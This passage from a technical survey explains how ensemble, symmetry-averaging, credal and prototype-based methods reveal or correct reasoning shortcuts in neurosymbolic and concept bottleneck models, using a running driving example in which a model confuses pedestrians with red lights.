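If uncertainty shows where the labels leave a concept's meaning open, it can help decide which concept labels to collect. Marconato and colleagues tested this on pictures of coloured shapes. Each example had three pictures with three objects each, and the model had to decide whether the third picture followed a pattern shared by the first two, such as "all objects have the same colour". The rules treat all colours alike and all shapes alike, so a model can get every answer right even if it consistently swaps the names of colours or shapes, or predicts an object's shape from its colour.

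The researchers first labelled ten red squares, which was enough for the model to solve the task with a shortcut. They then repeatedly labelled the ten objects with the most uncertain combination of shape and colour. With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 such labels. With DeepProbLog's uncertainty alone, it levelled off at around 75%, no better than with randomly chosen objects. When a model is confident in its shortcut, its uncertainty is no help in finding the labels that would correct it.

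For the driving task, the same approach would suggest labelling scenes with a pedestrian but no red light. A thousand more scenes labelled only "stop" would not help, because they would all fit both meanings.

### Models that can express both readings

A single model can also represent "one or the other" if it doesn't predict the concepts independently. For example, an autoregressive model could give a red light a probability of 0.5, then give a pedestrian a probability of 0 if it sampled "red light" and 1 if it didn't. A stochastic CBM could come close by giving the two concepts logits with high variance and a strong negative correlation.

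*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2026) lists later methods of this kind, including a 2025 model by van Krieken and colleagues that learns an expressive joint distribution over the concepts. The survey by Marconato and colleagues also covers diffusion models, which can build up a combination of concepts over several steps, so earlier choices influence later ones.

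Removing the independence assumption lets the model represent the right uncertainty, but doesn't ensure that it will learn to. "Stop" is equally likely however the model divides probability between "only a pedestrian" and "only a red light", even if it gives one of them 100%. Something else in training has to favor an even split, such as a reward for entropy.

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf obtain the even split without training another model. They look for renamings of the concepts that leave every task label unchanged, then average the model's prediction over them. If exchanging "pedestrian" and "red light" never changes the action, a prediction of "only a red light" becomes 50% "only a red light" and 50% "only a pedestrian". The predicted actions stay the same, and so do the predictions for concepts that no renaming affects. On digit tasks, the averaged predictions were better calibrated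 than those of an ensemble trained to disagree.

The method depends on finding the exact symmetries of the rules and the data. If another driving rule treats pedestrians and red lights differently, the method can no longer exchange them, even if the network still confuses them. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf suggest an ensemble or a joint distribution for such partial symmetries. The averaging would also discard anything the model had learned from concept labels, unless the developer accounts for those labels when looking for symmetries.

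### When every member shares the shortcut

An ensemble can reveal a shortcut only if its members use different ones. Suppose five members each give "red light" a probability of 0.98 for an image of a pedestrian. The average is 0.98 and its entropy is 0.14 bits, all of it aleatoric by the calculation introduced earlier. The epistemic part is zero because the members agree, so the mistake looks confident and well supported to a user.

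If one of the five members outputs 0.02 instead, the average falls to 0.79 and the entropy rises to 0.75 bits, 0.60 of which comes from disagreement among the members. One differing output is therefore enough to raise a warning, though the warning doesn't show which output is right.

Training the members separately doesn't guarantee that they will disagree, because they usually have the same architecture, data and rules, and the same solution may be easiest for all of them to learn. On the task with four digit sums, a standard ensemble of Logic Tensor Networks had a concept calibration error of 0.69, almost the same as the 0.70 of a single network. BEARS reduced it to 0.36. But Marconato and colleagues found that the members of BEARS also tend to converge on a single shortcut when the weights γ₁ and γ₂ are too small. When the weights are too large, the members differ but may fit the labels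 less well.

Similar methods exist for CBMs that learn their own label predictor. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues generate many CBMs with nearly equal accuracy but different internal logic. The set of all such models for a task is called a Rashomon set. Their method adds small trainable modules to a shared network and rewards differences in the concepts. This produces the whole collection in one training run and uses much less memory than the alternatives they tested. A user can choose a model whose logic makes sense, or abstain when the models disagree.

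### Ambiguous images and ambiguous training

Suppose a ProbCBM has learned to output "red light" for pedestrians. Its variance measures only aleatoric uncertainty, so it may rise when fog half hides a pedestrian but will probably stay low when the pedestrian is in plain view. The variance does not show the epistemic uncertainty about whether the "red light" output means a red light.

This epistemic uncertainty is unusual because more data of the same type would not reduce it. Only concept labels, or a task in which pedestrians and red lights require different outputs, could settle what the concepts mean.

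In the comparison with BEARS, ProbCBM's concept layer was trained without concept labels, so only the action labels and a weak KL term shaped its distributions. ProbCBM lowered calibration error on driving from 0.84 to 0.68, but barely lowered it on digits. One possible reason is that once the model is certain of a red light, the action no longer depends on whether there is a pedestrian. The KL term can then widen the "pedestrian" distribution without making the action prediction worse. A user would see a confident "red light" and an uncertain "pedestrian" even when the image shows a pedestrian and no red light.

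The credal CBM of Mukherjee and colleagues reports epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. Five small concept predictors, or heads, share one frozen text encoder. For each concept, the model reports the interval from the lowest to the highest of their probabilities and uses the variance between the heads as the epistemic uncertainty. A separate output, trained to predict how much human annotators disagree, gives the aleatoric uncertainty. If the heads gave "pedestrian" probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95 for a clear image, the epistemic uncertainty would be high and the aleatoric uncertainty low.

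The intervals describe each concept separately, so they lose the link between "pedestrian" and "red light". Suppose the score for "stop" is 2 × pedestrian + 2 × red light − 1. One head outputs 0.95 and 0.05, another outputs 0.05 and 0.95, and both give a score of 1. But each concept's interval runs from 0.05 to 0.95, so the lowest values together give a score of −0.8 and the highest give 2.8. The intervals therefore make the decision to stop look doubtful, although both heads give the same score.

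Mukherjee and colleagues tested the model on text with concept labels, so their results do not show whether it would detect a reasoning shortcut. On restaurant reviews, the rank correlation between epistemic uncertainty and errors was 0.25 with one of their encoders, compared with 0.19 for a group of CBMs and 0.16 for ProbCBM. The model's heads differ in ways such as size and dropout rate, but the loss does not reward them for giving concepts different meanings. Without concept labels, they could easily all learn the same shortcut.

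### Anchoring concepts with labelled examples

A few concept labels can sometimes remove the ambiguity altogether. *Right for the Right Reasons* uses them to build prototypes, which are average embeddings of the labelled examples of each concept value. The model computes probabilities from the squared distances between a new image's embedding and the prototypes:

P(value c) = exp(−d_c²) / Σ exp(−d_c′²)

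A yes-or-no concept such as "pedestrian" has one prototype for "present" and one for "absent". If the squared distances to them are 1 and 3, respectively, the probability of a pedestrian is 88%.

The rules still allow both readings of a scene labelled "stop", but the distances to the prototypes now favour one of them. A scene that resembles the labelled pedestrians will tend to move closer to their prototype during training. An ordinary network can also learn from a few labelled images, but its loss on all the other images depends only on the rules and the task labels. It can therefore fit the labelled pedestrians and still use the shortcut on the other images.

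With one labelled example per concept, this method raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 4% to 96% on a digit task and from 25% to 94% on the coloured shapes in rsbench. The method needs labelled examples of at least two values in each group of mutually exclusive values. It places the remaining prototypes at random near the known ones. The paper also reports significantly better concepts on BDD-OIA with very few labels.

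The method's theory assumes that images with the same concept value form a cluster around one prototype. This is plausible for single digits but less so for traffic scenes. If the few labelled pedestrians are all at crossings, the prototype for "present" may represent crossings as much as pedestrians. A pedestrian on an open road could then be closer to the prototype for "absent". Labelling pedestrians in varied settings, including some without traffic lights, would probably help more than labelling many similar scenes.

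*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* starts with one labelled image per concept and adds altered copies of it. Before training, the method stores concept combinations that satisfy the rules. For each training image, it selects combinations that give the correct label, weights them by how well they match the prototypes, and trains the network towards the weighted result. For a scene labelled "stop", the combination "only a pedestrian" would get a high weight if the scene resembled the labelled pedestrian.

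It raised digit accuracy from 27% to 96% on a task with sums and from 32% to 99% on small Sudoku boards, compared with an earlier method that searched the allowed combinations without prototypes. It performed about as well as prototypes combined with a hand-designed loss and cut training time per epoch by up to half. The tests covered digits, Sudoku and coloured shapes, but not driving.

Prototypes can also show a person what a concept means. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) cuts each image into parts and matches every part to a learned prototype, which is a part of a training image. The part takes on that prototype's concepts. A table lists each prototype's picture beside its concepts, so a developer who finds a picture of a pedestrian listed as "red light" can correct the entry, and the correction applies to every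 image that matches the prototype. The developer can find the mistake even when the model is confident in it, but the model needs concept labels and a way to segment the images.
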